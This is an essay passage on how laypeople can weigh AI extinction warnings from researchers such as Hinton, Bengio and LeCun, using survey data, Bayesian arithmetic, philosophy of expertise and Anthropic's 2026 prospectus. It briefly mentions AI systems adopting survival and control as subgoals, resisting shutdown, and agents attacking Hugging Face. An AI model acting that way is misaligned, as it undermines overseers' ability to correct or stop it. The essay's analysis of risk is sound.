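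AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that activists produced the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. Those respondents probably didn't take part to warn about AI. But they still chose to take part, so their answers can't rule out a gap of 9 points.

In an earlier survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was somewhat lower, at 2%. That survey, from 2019, had a slightly better response rate, with 524 of 2,652 researchers answering. The true median for the field could well be 2% or 3%.

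Samples of people with a particular interest in the subject give much higher answers. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares studied answered an adapted version of the extinction question, and its median before the talk was about ten times the surveyed researchers'. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of the participants gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The AI Impacts sample looks fairly ordinary by comparison.

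### Whether knowledge raises concern

Field also asked people how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's argument that AI systems will adopt survival and control as subgoals. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this idea fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. In general, the people least familiar with safety research were the least concerned.

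One reading, which Field leans towards, is that researchers become more concerned as they learn more about AI risk. Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments, rather than having rejected them. If so, Hinton's warning should count for more than the opinion of a colleague who has never looked into the subject.

The other possible explanation is that concerned people seek out the knowledge, since someone who finds the danger silly has little reason to read about it. Similarly, people who know a lot of theology are more likely than average to believe in God, largely because believers are the ones who study it.

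Field's data can't settle this, but they include one relevant experiment. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading a short text, picked at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect. This slightly favours the second interpretation, but only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is much less than knowing a field.

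The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, about ten at most, who know the terms from their jobs and were much more worried than the other respondents. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue with about as much justification that ignorance raises concern.

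In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues say this could also be because worried people think about it more. A better test would be to offer randomly chosen researchers places on a long AI safety course that includes the main objections, then ask everyone, including those not offered a place, for their estimates a year later.

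### How much a hundred agreeing experts add

If 100 experts make independent estimates, their mistakes largely cancel out and the average is much better than a typical estimate. If they all make the same mistake, the average contains it too. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate and that the average correlation between their errors is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

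*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the group counts as 100/30.7, or about 3, independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. At the same correlation, all 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey would also count as about 3, fewer than five equally accurate people whose errors were uncorrelated.

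The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors about extinction without knowing the true probability. Agreement doesn't reveal the correlation either. Experts may agree because they are all right, as they are about how backpropagation works, or because they share a mistake, as when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. But AI researchers take similar courses, read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so their errors are very unlikely to be independent.

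Correlated errors are probably a bigger problem for language models than for researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked the extinction question of 241 models, which learned from much of the same text. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the 241 answers provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

A famous person can make the errors of independent experts correlated. Suppose that each researcher first makes a private estimate, then hears Hinton's and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. If Hinton is as accurate as everyone else and all the original errors are independent, the correlation between any two researchers' new errors is

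*w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

If everyone moves 40% of the way toward Hinton's estimate, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.31, and 100 researchers count as about 3 independent ones. Moving is still sensible for each researcher, because combining two estimates reduces a typical researcher's error by 28%. But the typical error of the group's average becomes four times as large, because everyone now shares part of Hinton's error. The average improves only if Hinton's typical error is less than a fifth of everyone else's.

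In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the other group members' estimates or the average, and others saw neither. Among students who saw this information, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

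Simon Farrell reanalysed the data later that year and objected that individual students had become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues replied that individuals can improve while the group develops tunnel vision. Both points can be true, as in the example with Hinton.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola posed a stronger challenge in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They ran larger experiments in which they controlled who saw whose answers. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people with good first guesses changed them less than people with bad ones. When everyone could see the answers of one central person, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if it pulled the average towards the truth.

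These experiments used questions with known answers, and it is not clear that AI researchers follow Hinton in this way. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google. The median estimate stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, when estimates should have risen if Hinton had pulled his colleagues towards his own. The comparison is imperfect, because the later survey covered more conferences and LeCun was arguing for lower estimates. Still, it suggests that the 5% median does not come from Hinton, especially as it was the same in 2016.

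Hinton already takes the opinions of less worried colleagues into account in his usual figure of 10% to 20%, so averaging it with a survey of those colleagues counts their opinions twice.

### How typical Hinton and Bengio are

Hinton and Bengio are fairly typical of researchers in being concerned about the risks of AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% said the problem Russell warns about, machines that do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, is very important or among the most important in the field. But most researchers are also hopeful. In the same survey, 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balance the risks.

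Bengio and Hinton are more worried than most of their colleagues. In 2023 Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, which may include disasters short of extinction. In an AI Impacts survey that Bengio took himself, about a quarter of the researchers asked about future AI advances gave roughly 20% or more, so estimates as high as his are common. Hinton's usual figure is common too, since nearly half gave at least 10%, but his personal estimate of more than 50% is much further from the median. LeCun's estimate of less than 1% is also atypical, since it is at most a fifth of the median.

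Hinton and Bengio differ most from the field in what they want governments to do. Researchers seem to favour more regulation, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts that O'Donovan and colleagues cite. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred a faster pace, 27% the current one and 35% a slower one, including 5% who chose "much slower". None of the three surveys included a question about a ban on superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio have both called for, and all three took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hinton has also argued against releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download, whereas most of the researchers in the UCL survey wanted advanced models to be open source.

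## How a non-expert can weigh a famous researcher's warning

Few people can check Hinton's reasoning about AI, so most have to decide how far to trust him. Philosophers have suggested several ways to choose between experts who disagree, and these help a little with the dispute over AI but do not settle it. It often helps more for people to ask how a warning reached them, because reporters seek out researchers who have something alarming to say. Some precautions also make sense even if the danger is very unlikely, so people can support them without first deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

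### When it is rational to rely on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that the common ideal of a rational person who examines the evidence and thinks for herself is unrealistic. Hardwig, an American philosopher, believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity theory is correct, although he had studied neither and had struggled with first-year calculus. With years of work he might have checked one or two such beliefs, but life is too short to check them all. He argues that anyone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions than someone who trusted the right people.

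Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. A patient may not understand the evidence for her diagnosis, but she can know that her doctor trained for years and examined her properly. She can also ask other doctors about him, though she then relies on them instead. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson must defer to people she accepts as experts. Even if she picks a lesser expert by mistake, that person's opinion will be better than her own.

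Hardwig's argument supports deferring to Hinton on how neural networks learn, but it gives less support for deferring to him on whether AI will cause human extinction. Hardwig calls people experts because they have studied a subject long and systematically, and he expects them to be more accurate than laypeople when such study is a good way to find the answer. Nobody knows whether any amount of research today can show if people will control the AI systems of 2040. Hardwig also admits that laypeople cannot rationally defer to experts if they have no way to find out who the experts are. He calls choosing between doctors who disagree an "excruciating" practical problem and does not solve it.

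### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a novice can look at when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records.

Goldman divides the statements in an argument into *esoteric* ones, which only specialists can check, and *exoteric* ones, which anybody can. LeCun's claim that no system can list every possible next frame of a video is esoteric. His claim that people will stay in charge of cleverer machines, as professors stay in charge of clever students, is exoteric, because anyone who has had a boss can think about it. Much of the dispute over AI is exoteric, so a non-expert can contribute more to it than to a dispute about particle physics.

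For claims a non-expert can't assess directly, Goldman suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other has no reply. But he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. In June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules. Such a small shift is weak evidence of who argued better, and even weaker evidence of who was right.

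Counting the experts on each side works only if they think for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Even a colleague who sometimes disagrees with Hinton adds no evidence by agreeing with him if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. If she would agree 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right.

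Bengio and Russell have some claim to this kind of independence. Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause before Hinton left Google, and Russell's book came out in 2019, so neither was simply following him. But all three have read many of the same arguments. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should weigh the evidence in their field for themselves, even if everyone else should defer to experts. If a researcher adopts Hinton's opinion out of respect, the number of experts who agree becomes less useful to people who rely on it.

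Goldman treats degrees and prizes as a record of what other experts think of someone's competence. These credentials are a good reason to prefer Hinton to an unknown blogger, but they do not help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun, because both won the same prize, and it was for work on neural networks rather than on extinction risk.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right town can see whether she was correct. Forecasts about test scores and radiologists' jobs become checkable in the same way, but a forecast of extinction does not, and the leading researchers' records on other questions are short and mixed.

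A researcher's interests and biases are often the easiest facts for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may exist because companies chose to study their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to make a reader cautious.

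### Whether a novice can apply such tests

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. She ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, to the leaders of the field, whom people can recognise by honours such as the Nobel Prize. On this scale Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all at the top for machine learning. The scale is much harder to use for a question that spans several fields.

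Anderson adds a test that Goldman largely omits, *epistemic responsibility*. A responsible scientist answers to other researchers. It is a bad sign if someone takes a claim to the press or to politicians before making the case to experts, or keeps repeating it after a public refutation without replying. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution claims there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists the ancestors of the whale, starting with a four-legged land animal, and the man simply repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered.

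Hinton took his warning to the press first, in May 2023. A year later he and Bengio made their case in the journal *Science*, with many co-authors. He has admitted that his forecast about radiologists was wrong. LeCun argues mostly in interviews and on social media, but he responds to objections, for instance by distinguishing pure language models from systems that search for solutions. Neither Hinton nor LeCun behaves like the man in Anderson's example, so her test does not separate them.

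Anderson's advice on consensus is clearer. Laypeople should accept a conclusion once nearly all trustworthy experts agree on it, as they do about climate change, and suspend judgement until then. Experts on AI disagree about the risk of extinction, so her advice would be to have no firm opinion on it. That is sensible as a rule for belief, but a government still has to decide whether to act before the experts agree.

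In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that such criteria are the right ones but objects that novices cannot apply them reliably in the cases where they most need them. Some dependence among experts is healthy, because every scientist has to trust co-authors and neighbouring fields. To judge whether experts are agreeing too readily, one has to know how much people in that field ought to rely on each other, which takes a good deal of expertise. A well-prepared industry spokesman may also outperform a real expert in a debate. Levy argues that in practice people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who already trusts Hinton or LeCun, for example, will find that researcher's allies credible.

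Levy's objection is persuasive about arguments and head counts, but less so about facts that take no expertise to check, such as who pays a researcher or whether a dated forecast came true. *Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens*, which discusses a suspended trial of an Ebola vaccine in Ghana, proposes that experts should help laypeople assess them. AI researchers could easily do this. For example, Hinton and LeCun could each publish a list of their investments, their dated forecasts and the evidence that would change their minds.

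### How much one warning should change a listener's mind

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend of the essayist whom AI safety researchers had failed to convince, but who changed his mind because of what Hinton said in May 2023. The essayist thinks the friend changed his view too much on one expert's word. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, offers a way to work out how large a change would have been reasonable.

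Suppose a listener starts with a 5% belief that the danger from AI is serious. She thinks that a prominent researcher has a 60% chance of warning about it if it is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't, since some people worry too much. She picks one researcher in advance, asks him, and he warns her. Her belief should now be

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 14%.

The warning nearly triples the probability she assigns to serious danger, but she still thinks the danger is probably not serious. Her estimate rises because researchers are three times as likely to warn when the danger is serious (60%) as when it is not (20%). If they were equally likely to warn in both cases, she would learn nothing from the warning.

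People seldom hear about a warning in this way. Suppose instead that there are 20 prominent researchers who judge independently, and that the press reports on anyone who gives a warning. If the danger is not serious, the chance that at least one of them warns is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

Some famous researcher would almost certainly warn about AI even if the danger were not serious, and the chance is practically 100% if it is. A listener who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and who learns only that some famous researcher has given a warning, should therefore raise that estimate to about 5.1%. Reading about the same researcher's warning every few weeks adds no further evidence.

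The share of researchers who warn is much more informative. Each researcher who warns multiplies the odds of serious danger by 3 (60% divided by 20%), and each one who doesn't halves them (40% divided by 80%). The middle column below shows the results for a listener who starts with a 5% probability of serious danger. These results are far too extreme because researchers influence one another and share the same training. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, twenty researchers provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Raising the combined multiplier to the power 3/20 roughly corrects for this and gives the last column.

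| Researchers who warn, out of 20 | Belief if all are independent | Belief if they count as three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| 8 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 9% |
| 12 | 99% | 14% |

With the more realistic figures, a majority of 12 out of 20 gives the listener about as much evidence as the opinion of one independent researcher whom the listener had picked in advance.

A reader should choose which researchers to count before checking who has warned. The Turing Award committee named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together for their scientific work, years before they publicly disagreed about extinction. Two of the three now warn, which by the same arithmetic would raise a belief of 5% to about 19% if their judgments were independent. Adding Russell because he also warns would bias the count. Researchers the press has never quoted may be worried or calm, so a fair count has to come from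 surveys, which include people with no story to tell.

### What each speaker stands to gain

A motive matters because it changes how likely people are to say something that isn't true. Suppose a company head has a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is serious and a 50% chance if it isn't, because warnings also suit his business. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that the danger was serious should raise that only to about 6% after hearing him. Now suppose a researcher would lose her job by speaking out, so she has a 30% chance of warning if the danger is serious and a 5% chance if it isn't. Her warning should raise the same reader's estimate from 5% to 24%. Nobody knows the true figures for anyone in the AI dispute, but the example shows why a self-interested warning deserves little weight and why it still shouldn't be treated as evidence against the danger.

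Hinton gave up a post at Google, though at an age when most people have retired. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but people have also given up fortunes for false beliefs. Someone who leaves to warn of a danger also has a new reason to maintain that it is real, since their audience and reputation may now depend on it.

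LeCun has been both a sceptic employed by a developer and a critic with a rival programme. Until the end of 2025 he worked for Meta, which let anyone download its models for free and had much to lose from strict rules. Nick Clegg, when he was in charge of Meta's global affairs, was also sceptical of distant dangers. LeCun's new company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end. But he was already saying this while Meta was spending billions on them, so he probably means it.

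Bengio also has a rival programme, and his warnings about AI agents are the best argument for funding his non-profit, LawZero. A reader who discounts LeCun's views for this reason should discount Bengio's too, though perhaps by less, since Bengio will not get rich if LawZero succeeds.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, has called talk of extinction from AI "complete nonsense" (Direct Message News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'*, 2026). He would very likely say this whether or not it was true, so his opinion is weak evidence either way.

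Nobody can check a researcher's hidden motives. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) attacks the sceptics' arguments at length but declines to speculate about whether they have ulterior motives. That is a good rule for both sides. Readers can discount for a salary or shareholding they know about, and otherwise judge the argument.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion,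 but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, so he has an interest too. The paper's argument is sound but limited, because finding no evidence that the talk raised investment doesn't test whether it did.

When Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026, it had to present its warnings to the people whose money it wanted. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX.

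The law requires a company selling shares to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Lawyers therefore have reasons to write a long list of risks whatever the founders believe, so the list's length is not good evidence of sincerity. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400.

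The founders' letter in the same filing is a better guide, since nobody forced them to stress safety there. They make the danger part of their sales pitch by presenting Anthropic as a company founded in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". The timing of other warnings also invites suspicion. In June, Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight.

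Some of the people most worried about AI share this suspicion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, signed a protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the signatories included Nobel and Turing laureates, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and a leading campaigner for faster AI development who goes by Beff Jezos online. They hardly agree about how dangerous AI is, but a person can believe in the danger and still think a company is using it to sell itself.

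The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings may have attracted buyers, or buyers may have skipped them as legal boilerplate, or believed them and bought anyway. Paul Kedrosky, an investor whom Kennedy interviewed, compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon", with people trying to make some money before things got worse. We can't tell from the share price which explanation is right. An experiment could test them by showing professional investors a prospectus with or without the passages on extinction and asking what they would pay.

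The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper in 2016 on how AI systems could cause accidents, when he worked at Google and had no company of his own to promote. And it cannot explain why Hinton, who doesn't sell Anthropic's products, gives much the same warning. Hinton told Kennedy that it is good that Anthropic at least warns of the dangers, but that its argument about China does not convince him. This is a sensible way to treat a company's statements, since its warning may be sincere, true and useful to the company all at once, while its policy needs a separate defence.

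### When a low probability is enough

A non-expert may not need to decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right. Price (2023), a philosopher who helped to set up a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Ignoring a real danger of extinction would be far worse than investigating a false one, so Price thinks people who want to dismiss the danger need a much stronger case than those who want to look into it.

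Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. The engineers were much closer, since two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster. Price admits the comparison is imperfect, because Boisjoly was warning about a part his own team knew intimately.

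Price makes his argument in words, but the expected-value test gives the threshold. A measure that costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk of losing *L* is worth taking if the probability of disaster, *p*, is high enough that

*p* > *C* / (*fL*).

If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, far less than American regulators use, then *L* is $8 quadrillion. A testing programme that costs $10 billion and removes only 1% of the risk is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. LeCun puts the risk below 1%. If he means 0.1%, the programme is still well worth its cost.

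Not knowing which expert to believe matters less here than one might expect. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, a listener who weights them equally arrives at about 5%. Giving the more worried expert only a tenth of the weight still yields about 1%. Because the higher estimate dominates the average, modest precautions are easy to justify. But averaging also gives great influence to whoever names the biggest number, so a listener needs some reason to give that person any weight at all.

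The argument gets weaker as the measures get more expensive. Suppose that a long ban on advanced AI would cost the world $20 trillion. If it removed half the risk, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. If other countries ignored it and it removed only 1% of the risk, the probability would have to be above 25%. In that second case, Hinton and LeCun's disagreement about the probability, *p*, matters less than the fraction of the risk removed, *f*, and neither of them has special knowledge of *f*. Also, if advanced AI could prevent even one in twenty of the about 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in three million more deaths.

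Measures against one catastrophe can also make another more likely. Suppose that a slowdown raises the probability of some equally large disaster by *q*, perhaps because a less careful country builds the most powerful systems first. The condition for acting becomes

*p* × *f* > *q* + *C* / *L*.

When *L* is enormous, the last term almost vanishes, and the decision depends on whether the measure removes more risk than it creates. If *p* is 5% and *f* is 10%, the measure reduces the risk by half a percentage point, and a *q* of half a point would cancel the benefit. Pointing out that everyone might die does not help here, because both sides can say it. Anthropic's argument about China has this form, and anyone who rejects it, as Hinton does, needs an estimate of *q*, the risk the measure creates.

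Small probabilities can also lead people to absurd conclusions. In what philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worth it. Price replies that this problem does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That is true of the survey median of 5%. But those numbers are guesses, as Hinton says himself, and surveying many experts does not turn their guesses into a measurement.

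Very low guesses have a similar problem. Someone who says the risk is one in a million must be extremely sure of his argument. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case would be 5%, his overall estimate should be about one in 2,000, which is still high enough to justify the testing programme.

Overestimates add up when people consider many possible disasters. Suppose 1,000 imaginable catastrophes each have a true probability of one in a million, and experts overestimate 2% of them by a factor of a thousand. Twenty will then appear to have a probability of one in 1,000, which is above the threshold of one in 8,000. Spending $10 billion on each would cost $200 billion and achieve almost nothing. Governments can limit this waste by starting with measures that also improve the estimate, such as independent tests of whether AI systems resist being shut down,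 and spending more only if the results are bad.
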